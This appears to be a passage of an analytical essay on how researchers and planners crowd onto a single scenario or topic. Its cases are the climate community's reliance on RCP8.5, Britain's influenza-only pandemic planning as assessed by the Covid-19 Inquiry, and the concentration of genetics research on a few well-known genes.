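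Hausfather, Peters and Forster agree that the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5, and blame its misuse partly on poor communication between energy modellers and climate scientists. But they think that cheaper clean energy and climate policy have also improved the outlook. They estimate this real progress at 0.7°C, the difference between the average baseline in the IPCC's database (about 3.5°C) and the medium scenario (about 2.8°C in their provisional figures). RCP8.5 was 1°C above that baseline, so by their figures about three fifths of the apparent improvement comes from dropping a scenario that had never been likely.

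Pielke could reply that the average baseline is also too high. If nearly all the baselines relied on the same theory of coal, averaging them doesn't remove the error, just as averaging forecasts copied from Ana doesn't remove hers. Progress would then be smaller than 0.7°C. But Hausfather and colleagues have some independent support. Before the Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker put warming without further policy at about 3.5°C and 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate, which assumes the policies in force when it is made, has since fallen to 2.6°C. Hausfather and colleagues also point out that the IPCC's database already includes some of the fall in clean-energy costs since 2011, which would make their estimate of progress too low.

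The coal argument still applies in part to the new high scenario. In a comment on Schmidt's post, Pielke quoted Van Vuuren and colleagues as saying that the scenario would require burning considerably more fossil fuel than today's estimated reserves. It could still happen, since reserves include only what companies could extract at current prices and with current technology, but the top of the new range still depends on people finding it worthwhile to extract much more.

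### What the concentration cost

The harm from relying on RCP8.5 depends on what a study used it for. Research on how maize responds to 4°C of warming is still useful, whatever scenario produced the heat, but a projection for maize in 2090 misleads readers who take RCP8.5 for a forecast. A bank that tests its loans against projected conditions in 2090 can be misled in the same way. Pielke and Ritchie say that government estimates of the damage from each tonne of CO2 also relied on the IPCC scenarios, as did products that consultants sell to companies. Nobody has estimated the total harm from these errors.

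Dropping high scenarios altogether would also have had a drawback. Schmidt describes ice sheet models that researchers ran under RCP8.5 and RCP2.6. Even under RCP8.5, none of them showed Greenland's ice melting as fast as it actually was. If a model responds too weakly, running it with exaggerated emissions can give a more realistic result than running it with realistic emissions.

The two sides largely agree that scenarios should be updated far more often. The last set took so long to prepare that several of the years it projected had passed before the climate results were ready. Schmidt thinks annual updates are feasible if funders pay for them, and Pielke points to the International Energy Agency, which already revises its scenarios every year. Pielke would also separate the scenarios that modellers use for experiments from those that engineers and banks use for planning. Planners would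 then have less reason to use an extreme scenario just because it dominates the research. More frequent updates would limit how long everyone shares the same mistake, but they would not stop researchers from crowding onto one scenario.

Researchers are most likely to cluster next on the new medium scenario, because it is the only one that simply continues current policies. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as the most likely future, but many users ignored the warnings that the designers of the RCPs gave.

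## British pandemic planning for influenza

British pandemic planners relied on one extreme scenario, much as climate researchers had relied on RCP8.5. In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, its chair, Hallett (2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She blamed this partly on "groupthink", in which people go along with a group's shared assumptions instead of questioning them. Her evidence clearly shows that planning concentrated on influenza, but it supports other explanations at least as well as groupthink.

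### Two scenarios for every disease

The British government's Cabinet Office kept a classified assessment of the emergencies that might strike the country and published a version of it, the National Risk Register. For each kind of emergency, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but still plausible version of the event, and estimated its likelihood and the harm it would do. They intended the scenario for planning, not as a prediction. In 2014 and 2016 they left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years.

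Infectious diseases had two scenarios. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other stood for every other new disease.

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: other casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
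| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, Britain had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. This was over a thousand times the 2019 planning figure for a new disease and a little more than a quarter of the figure for influenza, though far more people would have died without lockdowns and vaccines. Officials had no scenario in which a disease other than influenza spread through the whole population.

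The health department based the small figures on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. It did so even though an expert committee had advised in February 2013 that another new disease was likely to appear and that it could not yet estimate the impact. Hallett calls the use of SARS a significant error because it implied to planners that a new disease would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic.

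Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and could have reached different conclusions. Scottish officials mostly took the British assessment and replaced the population figures with Scottish ones. Northern Ireland followed the British approach, and Wales had no national risk register of its own. Mark Drakeford, then first minister of Wales, told the inquiry that for some purposes it was sensible to rely on London's expertise and capacity. That was reasonable for a small government, but it meant that the four governments' agreement reflected a single judgement, much as several AI timelines may rest on one person's analysis.

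### The strategy, the stockpiles and the exercises

The only pandemic strategy for the whole country dated from 2011. National planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5 per cent of those would die, or up to about 837,500 people in the 2020 population of 67 million. They thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new influenza virus, so they told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths over 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks. Healthy people were to carry on with their normal lives as far as possible.

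The strategy did state that planners could adapt it to a disease such as SARS, and officials had a saying, "ready for flu, ready for anything". From 2008 to 2019 the risk assessments also referred to a separate national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for this plan but never received it, and she doubts that it existed. She obtained only interim plans that public health agencies had written for their own use.

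Advice on stockpiles also focused on influenza. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the government's committee on vaccination, said that as far as he knew the health department had never asked the committee about vaccines or stockpiles for other kinds of pandemic. Christopher Wormald, the department's top official, told the inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out of protective equipment during Covid-19, but that some places ran short and some staff had to use the wrong kind. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said it was difficult to get supplies out of the stockpiles quickly.

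The exercises were more varied. Hallett's timeline shows 13 important ones between 2003 and 2018, of which six simulated influenza and five simulated SARS or MERS, another deadly coronavirus. But planners rehearsed only limited outbreaks of coronaviruses, and no exercise simulated a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza.

The largest recent exercise was Cygnus, in October 2016, when more than 950 people spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early on. The organisers concluded that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe pandemic. A few months later, a committee of ministers agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and using more radical ways to slow transmission. Officials set up a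 board to follow up on the exercise, but its work plan included none of the three.

### What officials had not planned

Public Health England, the agency responsible for detecting outbreaks, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease. Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, said the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing, in which staff find and warn everyone an infected person has met. England had four specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each.

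Border officials had screened travellers for Ebola, and in November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme that included emergency plans and quarantine facilities at ports. The programme was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Nobody had worked out the costs and benefits of closing the border, testing arrivals or making them quarantine.

No one had planned a long lockdown either. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that officials improvised it during the emergency, without guidelines on when to start one or clear expectations of what it would achieve. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, said the Treasury had not planned for people staying at home for months and that, as far as he knew, no other Western finance ministry had either. He thought nobody had considered it possible until China did it. If so, many governments overlooked the same possibility,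 though that alone doesn't show that they copied each other.

### The warning from the MERS exercise

Officials had a chance to discover some of these gaps in February 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak in Britain. It began with three hospital patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had dealt with a real outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people and checked temperatures at the border. They also discussed whether isolation should be compulsory and whether to use hotels for it, questions that ministers faced in 2020.

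The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing for MERS, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning these actions but did not do so. Wormald said the department had partly carried out some of them. It never finished the paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine, and it had put a separate study of quarantine in East Asia on hold to save staff time. Councils did not learn of the exercise, and the body that represents them first heard of it in 2022, through the inquiry.

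Participants had identified several of the right questions about a coronavirus pandemic, but nobody was responsible for answering them. A failure to imagine such a pandemic therefore only partly explains why planners neglected it.

### Five flaws and "groupthink"

Hallett found five flaws in the way the government assessed risk:

- Officials relied too much on a single scenario and its likelihood.
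- They planned to deal with illness and death, not to prevent them.
- They paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, could cause others, such as the economic damage from a lockdown.
- They neglected long-term weaknesses such as poverty and poor health, and the people whom these would put at most risk.
- They did not connect the assessment to what the country could actually do, such as how many people it could test.

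Only the reliance on a single scenario is a matter of clustering. The rest would have weakened plans for any disease, including influenza.

Hallett's finding about groupthink is separate and concerns the experts who advised ministers. In her summary, she writes that groupthink often undermined their advice. In her chapter on advice, she is more cautious and lists it as something that "may have" affected the experts.

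Much of the evidence from advisers is about who set the agenda. Peter Horby chaired NERVTAG, the committee on new respiratory viruses, from 2018. He said the health department largely decided what the committee discussed and did not encourage members to raise other issues. Wendy Barclay, another member, said the department's tasks filled the meetings and left no time for the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. She had assumed that other groups might be discussing such matters. An earlier chair, Jonathan Van-Tam, thought a committee should keep to the questions it received.

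If this is right, the advisers could all have worried privately about coronaviruses and still advised only on influenza. In groupthink or opinion herding, by contrast, people drop or hide their doubts because others seem certain. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy, which is the evidence that best fits groupthink or opinion herding. But there would also have been no debate if everyone had independently thought influenza was the greatest danger.

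Some insiders and reviewers objected to parts of the system. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, warned that readers might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that departments were inconsistent in using the risk assessment to prevent emergencies. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound like a broken record. These objections were about how officials used the scenarios, not the choice of influenza, so they don't rule out groupthink on that choice. But they do show that disagreement could reach the top of government without changing much.

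### Whether influenza was the wrong choice

Someone judging in 2019 which pandemic was most likely, without knowing what anyone else thought, would very probably have chosen influenza. Hallett's table of past outbreaks includes six respiratory pandemics between 1889 and 2010. Influenza caused five, and researchers are unsure whether influenza or a coronavirus caused the other, in 1889. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year because they counted three in the twentieth century, though the table includes a fourth, a mild one in 1977. Hallett accepts that putting influenza first was understandable and that influenza is still the largest predictable threat from disease.

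It is harder to defend having no pandemic scenario, strategy or exercise for any disease other than influenza. If the 1889 virus was a coronavirus, about one respiratory pandemic in six was not influenza. Six cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but SARS and MERS had since shown that new coronaviruses could kill a large share of the people they infected. At odds of five to one, a planner could strongly favour influenza by dividing effort in proportion to the square of each probability. Other diseases would still get 1 part in 26, or about 4 per cent.

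Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, said the unit did not have the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a good reason not to write ten full plans, but a weaker reason not to change the influenza scenario to a new virus with no effective drug or vaccine and check which parts of the plan would fail.

Preparation for influenza itself was also weak. A country ready for 820,000 influenza deaths would have had spare hospital capacity, protective equipment it could distribute quickly and a workable plan for care homes, which would also have helped against Covid-19. Yet in June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete, and officials had not updated the strategy since 2011. The board responsible for the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government was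 moving staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, though Hallett points out that the work was already going to miss its deadline.

The most harmful assumption may have been that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading. Hancock told the inquiry that this was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He has an interest in blaming the strategy he inherited, because he was health secretary for 18 months before the pandemic and did not change it, but other witnesses partly agreed with him. Chris Whitty, who became England's chief medical officer in 2019, said officials had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, though he also thought it sensible to plan for failing to stop one.

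This error is connected to the focus on influenza. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next within a few days, which leaves little time to trace contacts, so pessimism about containing it was reasonable. In 2005, however, the Health Protection Agency, which preceded Public Health England, reported that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation had controlled SARS without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. Because influenza was the only pandemic on the list, pessimism about containing it became the policy for pandemics in general.

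Of the three possible errors, choosing the most likely scenario therefore seems the least serious. Failing to cover any other pandemic did more damage, mainly because it hid the need for large-scale testing and quarantine. Failing to finish the work probably mattered at least as much, since the MERS exercise had pointed to that need and officials still did not act. Had the register included another scenario, officials might not have acted on that either.

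### Countries that had faced SARS or MERS

After its MERS outbreak, South Korea added hospital and isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. It detected cases of Covid-19 in January 2020 and quickly isolated people who might spread the virus. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing quickly, made people quarantine if they might have been exposed, and restricted travel early. According to Hallett, these measures limited the spread. Wormald said the key difference was that South Korea could contain a much larger outbreak than Britain could.

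SARS caused no deaths in Britain, and the swine flu pandemic was so mild that many of the stockpiles went unused. Hallett thinks that pandemic gave the government a false sense of security.

The comparison shows that governments could have prepared for a coronavirus before 2020, which weakens the claim that Covid-19 was unforeseeable. But South Korea and Taiwan prepared for the disease that had last hurt them and might have been less ready for a severe influenza pandemic, so the comparison doesn't show that they were better at choosing scenarios. Witnesses also picked these two countries because they had done well, and the countries differ from Britain in more than planning. Still, laboratories and isolation beds are useful against many diseases, whatever prompted a government to pay for them.

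Nobody can say how much of Britain's loss came from concentrating on influenza. Government spending on Covid-19 will exceed an estimated £376 billion, but much of that would have been necessary even with good plans. Hallett says only that better preparation might have avoided some of the human and financial losses.

### Several scenarios and outside challengers

The government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods, and in 2021 the Academy recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. Hallett adopted the idea and added that assessments should consider prevention as well as consequences. Planners can use several scenarios to see which preparations work in most of them. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, both favoured building general capabilities over writing a plan for every disease. General capabilities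 would also ease some of Hammond's worry about capacity, since a laboratory that can test for any new virus can be built without guessing which one will come.

Whitty also suggested that advisory committees spend about 80 per cent of their time on the government's questions and 20 per cent on others. If a full agenda was the main problem, this is the most direct remedy and requires few resources.

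To counter groupthink, Hallett recommends red teams, groups whose job is to find weaknesses in a plan. She wants governments to bring them in regularly from outside the civil service and to include economists and social scientists as well as medical experts. The teams would also challenge the design of exercises and ask what would happen if the disease differed from the one expected.

Red teams address reputational herding because criticising a plan does little harm to the reputation of someone whose job is to criticise. Outsiders have more of this protection than civil servants, who may later need a promotion from the people whose plans they attacked. But an outside team would probably have agreed in 2016 that influenza was the most likely pandemic, as experts throughout the West did. It could have asked how the plan would stop a coronavirus, but the participants in Exercise Alice had asked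 much the same thing, so a red team would have made a difference only if someone had been obliged to answer its questions.

The government has partly adopted these remedies. Its 2022 risk assessment already had more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, though Hallett thought in 2024 that the improvements were unfinished. The UK government (2025) responded to her report in January 2025 and published an update that July. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the response promised stronger red teams at the centre of government but did not mention bringing them in from outside. It announced the largest pandemic exercise ever for autumn 2025 but did not commit to holding one at least every three years, as Hallett had proposed.

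*UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a Scottish Government progress report published in January 2026, shows that Scotland had planned only preliminary work on red teams by July 2025. In March 2026 the British government responded to the inquiry's second report, which covered decisions during the pandemic. Jones (2026), the minister responsible, set out the government's actions on 19 further recommendations. The government has promised to track its progress on a dashboard, which should make unfinished work easier to notice than it was after Exercise Alice.

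## Human genes that researchers pass over

Humans have about 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and biologists have had a nearly complete list of them since 2001. That list is a much better guide to what deserves attention than the handful of past pandemics British planners had. Nobody can list every possible future or every AI risk in that way, so genetics offers the clearest test of whether attention goes where it should.

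Geneticists also have a way to measure a gene's importance that doesn't depend on fashion, the genome-wide association study. Researchers search the genomes of many people for variants that are more common in those with a particular disease or trait than in those without it. Because they search the whole genome, they can find a link to a gene that nobody has studied.

The benchmark is better at showing that a gene matters than at showing how much. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compared these studies with burden tests, which check whether people with a broken copy of a gene differ from everyone else. Across 209 traits, only 26 per cent of the genes the burden tests picked out lay in the regions the association studies ranked highest. The gene *NPR2*, which other research had already linked to short stature,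 ranked second in the burden tests for height, but its region ranked 243rd in the association study.

Some genes have more known links to disease partly because their variants became common by chance, and common variants are easier to detect. A gene with twice as many links is therefore not necessarily twice as important. Association studies also can't show whether researchers could make progress on a gene.

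### Why early favourites stayed ahead

Most research on human genes concerns only about 2,000 of them. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues investigated why in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018). They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes, such as a gene's length and how active it is in different organs. They then trained a computer model on 90 per cent of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers on each of the rest. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. With only 15 of the features, it was 0.61.

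Biologists had suspected that all 15 features affected how easily they could study a gene with older methods. For example, a protein that is plentiful in many tissues was easier to find in the 1980s than a rare one. Stoeger and colleagues concluded that the amount of research on a gene depends more on how easy it was to study in the 1980s and 1990s than on its importance to the body or to disease. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in rank, and ease of study does not explain all of that, because the 15 features include how badly people tolerate mutations in the gene, which is also a sign of importance.

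The predictions improved when the model also included the year of the first paper on each gene (0.75), and improved further when it instead included the number of papers on the gene's counterparts in other species (0.87). Both variables are records of attention, so these results show that attention persists and spreads from animal research to human research, but not whether it was deserved in the first place.

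Research has remained concentrated on many of the same genes. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 were 16 per cent of all genes but accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015, about five times as much per gene as the others. Within families of closely related genes, the first member (such as *AKT1*) usually has more papers than the second (*AKT2*). The inequality between genes has hardly changed since 2000, although the completed genome gave scientists thousands of new genes to choose from.

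So researchers could have ended up studying the same genes without any herding, because everyone started with the ones that were easiest to study. One possible reason they stayed with those genes after methods improved is that earlier researchers had left behind tools for studying them, such as antibodies that stick to a particular protein and make it visible. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011) found that the availability of such tools had a dominating influence on which proteins scientists studied, and that a link to disease was not always enough to change the pattern. A biologist who picks a popular gene for its tools resembles the crop scientist who picked RCP8.5 for its shared data.

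The available tools only partly explain which genes get studied. About 27 per cent of genes had never had the equivalent of one full paper, yet for 83 per cent of those, Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could help in planning an experiment. *C1orf106* had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and often turned up in large experiments, but nobody had followed it up until shortly before 2018.

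It is harder to say whether the overall imbalance is excessive. The genes with the most attention were three to five times as likely to appear in association studies or to be genes that people can hardly do without. Stoeger and colleagues consider it disproportionate that these genes received about 13 times as much attention as the genes with the least. But if the value of research grows as the square root of effort, as in Sandberg's model, a topic three to five times as likely to matter should get 9 to 25 times the effort.

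Spending figures are better evidence that importance has too little influence. Stoeger and colleagues used each gene's features and the history of research on its counterparts in other species to predict how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had spent on it. These predictions were fairly accurate (a correlation of 0.70). Predictions from known links to disease were much less accurate (0.43), and adding those links to the first model raised its correlation only to 0.73.

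### Where neglected genes drop out

Scientists can now test nearly every gene in a single experiment, which should have drawn more attention to little-studied genes. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage at which these genes drop out of research. They compared the genes flagged in large experiments with those that the scientists went on to name in a title or abstract. In 15 of the studies, researchers had used the gene-editing method CRISPR to switch off genes throughout the genome. Those researchers found 9,268 genes whose loss changed the cells, and named 18 of them in a title or abstract. The pattern was similar for two of the three other methods that Richardson and colleagues examined.

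| Method | Studies | Genes flagged | Named in the studies' own titles or abstracts | Named in those of later papers citing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching genes off with CRISPR | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |
| Measuring gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
| Finding which proteins stick together | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
| Genome-wide association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |

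The small percentages are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. Fifteen abstracts that name 18 genes average about one each, and an abstract has no room for hundreds. Being flagged is also a weak sign of a gene's importance in some of these experiments, since the studies of gene activity together flagged 18,295 genes, nearly all that humans have.

The scientists' choice of which genes to name is evidence of bias. The 9,268 genes had received about as much earlier attention as genes in general, but the 18 were much better known, as were the 161 from the studies of gene activity. If the scientists had chosen at random from their own results, they would have named mostly obscure genes. Later papers that cited these studies either repeated the choice or corrected it only slightly.

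Little-studied genes therefore drop out mainly between the end of the experiment and the writing of the paper. Richardson and colleagues can't tell whether scientists lose interest when they scan the list of results, plan follow-up experiments or write the abstract. Of 45 proposed influences on which genes drop out, 33 had a detectable association in at least one type of experiment. The best numerical predictor was how many papers already existed on the gene. The best yes-or-no predictor was whether a shared catalogue stocked a plasmid (a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry a gene into cells) for it. The plasmid's availability may be as much a result of the gene's popularity as a cause, because laboratories make plasmids for genes they already study.

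### Old favourites and a new virus

Covid-19 began with no literature of its own, so biologists could have chosen afresh which human genes to study. Stoeger and Amaral (2020), in *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, examined 10,395 Covid-19 papers, published by mid-October 2020, that mentioned at least one human gene. They compared the genes in these papers with genes flagged in four genome-wide datasets as possibly affecting the infection. Depending on the dataset, 56 to 71 per cent of the flagged genes did not appear in any of the papers, compared with 81 per cent of all human genes. Most of the genes that did appear were already well studied. The typical one had more papers on other subjects than 80 per cent of human genes.

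The first 100 genes to appear in the Covid-19 literature later received about 31 times as many mentions each as the other genes in that literature, although they were only 29 per cent more likely to be in one of the four datasets. If the datasets are a fair measure of importance, that difference in mentions is far larger than even the square-root rule would justify.

These mention counts are only a rough measure. The second most mentioned gene makes C-reactive protein, which doctors measure in blood as a sign of inflammation, so many papers probably mention it because it was in the patients' test results. The most mentioned gene makes the protein that the virus uses to enter cells, which deserved attention whatever the datasets showed. Ten months was also a short time to start work on an unfamiliar gene, and in an emergency it made sense to begin with genes for which drugs and antibodies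 already existed. Stoeger and Amaral acknowledge these advantages. Their stronger warning is that, at the rate they observed, it could take several years for all the flagged genes in the less-studied half of the genome to be mentioned even once.

### The "Academic Bubbles" model

In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) model how scientists could keep working on a topic after bad news about it because their careers depend on citations.

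In the model, science has several fields, each with at most one active topic. Researchers can work on an active topic or search for a new one, and nobody else can observe their effort in either case. They find a new topic sooner when more of them search, and a topic matures sooner when more of them work on it. Once it matures, everyone learns whether it mattered. Society's output rises if it did and falls if it didn't, because in that case researchers put their effort in the wrong place.

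In Lowery and colleagues' model, everyone can see a rough signal of whether a topic is promising. A promising topic can later become "speculative", which represents bad news about it. They assume that a speculative topic has at most an even chance of mattering, so society would be better off if researchers dropped it and searched for another.

The researchers receive two kinds of reward. One depends on society's output, which changes only when a topic matures. The other is status, made up of citations and prestige. Researchers earn no citations while searching for a new topic. While they work on an active topic, they earn citations whether or not it will turn out to matter, and they earn them faster when more people are working on it.

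In a simplified example, finishing a topic is worth +1 if it matters and −1 if it doesn't. A topic with a 70 per cent chance of mattering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If bad news cuts that chance to 40 per cent, the value falls to −0.2, and a researcher who cares only about the outcome will leave. But if the citations earned along the way are worth another 0.3, staying is worth 0.1, while searching for a new topic might produce nothing for years. Everyone else faces the same choice, so they all stay until the topic matures. Lowery and colleagues call this an academic bubble, and it forms only if status matters enough in a career.

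One more published test can break an information cascade, but in an academic bubble everyone has already heard the bad news.

### What the papers on genes show

Lowery and colleagues tested parts of the model on 857,025 papers about human genes from 1980 to 2018. They measured a gene's importance by the number of diseases that association studies had linked to it. They called a gene understudied if, when the paper came out, it had fewer earlier papers than the median gene. They compared papers from the same journal and year, on the same class of disease and with the same lead scientist. Allowing for importance, they found that papers on understudied genes received 0.2 fewer citations a year, which is about 7 per cent of the average paper's 2.85.

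Richardson and colleagues, however, found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically collected more citations than papers on popular ones. In *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, Stoeger and Amaral (2022) similarly found that since the mid-2000s, papers on newly studied genes have been about twice as likely to become highly cited as papers on genes studied earlier.

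The years studied may explain part of the disagreement. Lowery and colleagues included the 1980s and 1990s, and earlier work had found a penalty around the turn of the millennium. The comparison within journals may explain more of it. Suppose a surprising paper on an obscure gene gets into a journal whose papers average 6 citations a year and receives 5.8, while a routine paper on a famous gene appears in a journal that averages 3 and receives 3. The paper on the obscure gene receives more citations, but it shows a penalty of 0.2 because it falls below its journal's average. A scientist choosing a gene also has reason to consider the chance of getting into the better journal, so the penalty within journals doesn't measure the full disadvantage of choosing an obscure one.

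Neither comparison includes projects that never led to a paper, and those may worry junior scientists most. According to Northwestern University's *Human Genes*, a summary of the 2018 study, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who focused on poorly understood genes were 50 per cent less likely to become independent researchers. The study counted people as independent once they had been the last-named author, usually the head of the laboratory, on at least two papers written with others. The disadvantage fell mainly on those who studied the least-studied fifth of genes, while those who studied the middle fifth did nearly as well as those who studied the most popular. Moving to a moderately popular gene therefore seems much less risky than moving to one of the least studied. The junior researchers on obscure genes may also have had less prominent supervisors, which would have hurt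 their careers whatever they studied.

Under the model, people whose careers depend less on citations should crowd less. Lowery and colleagues found that senior scientists and those employed in NIH's own laboratories chose less crowded genes, with weaker evidence that scientists outside the ten leading universities did too. This is the career test from the first section, and the results have the usual alternative explanations. Scientists in NIH's laboratories don't depend on outside grants, so they may choose less crowded genes because they don't have to satisfy cautious reviewers, rather than because they care less about citations. Scientists at less famous universities may avoid crowded genes because they expect to lose the race to richer laboratories.

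Papers on crowded genes also received more citations from clinical studies, though fewer from companies' patents. Lowery and colleagues take this as a sign that crowding among academics affects which discoveries move towards treatment. But clinical researchers might cite these papers because the crowded genes are more useful to patients in ways that the measure of importance only partly captures. The difference in patents is hard to interpret because such citations are rare, about one a year for every thousand papers. Stoeger and Amaral found no permanent clinical disadvantage for new genes. Papers on them were less likely to be cited in clinical trials if published between 2000 and 2009, but more likely if published in the 1980s.

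The model's central prediction is that researchers stay after bad news, but nobody has yet tested this on genes. Lowery and colleagues plan to examine how crowding changes when new association studies appear. In biomedicine more broadly, Evans and co-authors traced 28,504 subfields and found that those whose ideas had not spread far beyond their original scientific and social circles were more likely to lose popularity abruptly. Research on heart stem cells collapsed in this way, while cancer immunotherapy spread widely and kept growing. This pattern fits the idea of a bubble, but it doesn't show that citations kept researchers in the subfields that collapsed.

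### The mouse test

Crowded genes may attract citations because they are important in ways that association studies miss. To get around this, Lowery and colleagues used what economists call an instrument, something that makes a gene more popular without otherwise affecting citations. Their instrument was whether a gene has a counterpart in mice. Biologists can delete a mouse gene and see what goes wrong, so human genes with a mouse counterpart attract more research.

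The estimates from this method are far too large to take literally. They imply that working on an understudied gene reduces a paper's citations by 11.0 a year, or by 6.9 when comparing papers by the same scientist. An average paper receives only 2.85, so either loss would leave it with fewer than zero. The simple comparison gave a loss of 0.2.

Such large numbers come from dividing by a small difference. Papers on genes with a mouse counterpart were about 1.47 percentage points less likely to concern an understudied gene, and the estimates imply that they received about 0.16 more citations a year. If that small difference in crowding explains the whole 0.16, then working on an understudied gene must reduce a paper's citations by 0.16 divided by 0.0147, or about 11 a year.

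But a gene with a mouse counterpart is also easier to study well. Researchers can delete it in mice, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation in people, and other scientists may cite the resulting papers more for that reason. If better experiments added just 0.16 citations a year, they would produce the entire estimate even if crowding had no effect. If the true effect of crowding were the 0.2 from the simple comparison, it would account for only 0.003 of the 0.16. Genes that people share with mice may also perform more basic functions, which would be another reason to cite work on them.

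An instrument can validly give a larger estimate than a simple comparison, because it measures the effect only for genes whose popularity depends on the instrument. The smaller estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about 0.8 to about 13 lost citations. Even so, the mouse test adds little to the evidence for a citation penalty, which comes mainly from the simple comparison.

### Why universities might still reward citations

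Lowery and colleagues don't conclude that universities should stop rewarding citations, even if citations cause bubbles. Ideally everyone would do research, and only on promising topics. Society can't order this because it can't see how hard researchers work, so it has to reward something it can see, such as citations.

If rewards go only to finished topics that turn out to matter, researchers bear a lot of risk, since someone may work for ten years on a sensible idea and get no reward. Researchers also benefit from other people's discoveries, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In the model, fewer people then do research. It's even possible that nobody does, because a topic matures slowly when few people work on it, and nobody wants to start alone.

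Citations solve both problems by rewarding researchers for work along the way, which reduces their risk, and by drawing people to the same topic at the same time. As a result, people also stay on topics that are no longer promising. When research takes enough effort, the best available contract allows this, and society supports some worthless research in order to get the promising research done. Prizes for discovering new topics would encourage exploration but put more of the risk back on researchers.

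The argument is sound within the model, but nobody has measured whether real science needs this much insurance from citations. Universities and funders can insure scientists in other ways, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does by tolerating early failure. Stoeger and colleagues also recommended stable, long-term support for people who study the unknown. Funders who offer it have the difficult task of judging people without relying on citations, but scientists don't have to work on popular topics to get the money.

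### Paying people to study neglected genes

General encouragement to explore has done little to draw researchers to neglected genes, since scientists can call a project innovative and still study a familiar gene. Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH grants for innovative or exploratory research followed the same pattern as ordinary grants, with about half the publications covering the most-studied 5 per cent of genes.

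NIH took a more direct approach in 2014 with a programme called Illuminating the Druggable Genome. It covered three families of proteins that often make good drug targets, and concentrated on members with few publications and no standard NIH research grants. The programme had a budget of $25.5 million for its pilot phase and $71 million for its main phase, which ended in 2023 (Sharma 2024, *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program*). Much of the work went into tools, including a public database of what scientists know about every human protein, and chemicals and tests for the neglected ones. The programme also worked with another NIH programme to develop mice lacking 27 little-studied genes.

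Scientists in the programme thought Stoeger and colleagues had overlooked such efforts. Oprea, Jan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Far away from the lamppost* that an international project to delete every gene in mice had already investigated 47 per cent of the 500 promising but neglected genes on Stoeger and colleagues' list. They also thought public projects were producing data and tools faster than researchers could learn about them. If so, some genes remain neglected because biologists don't know what is already available.

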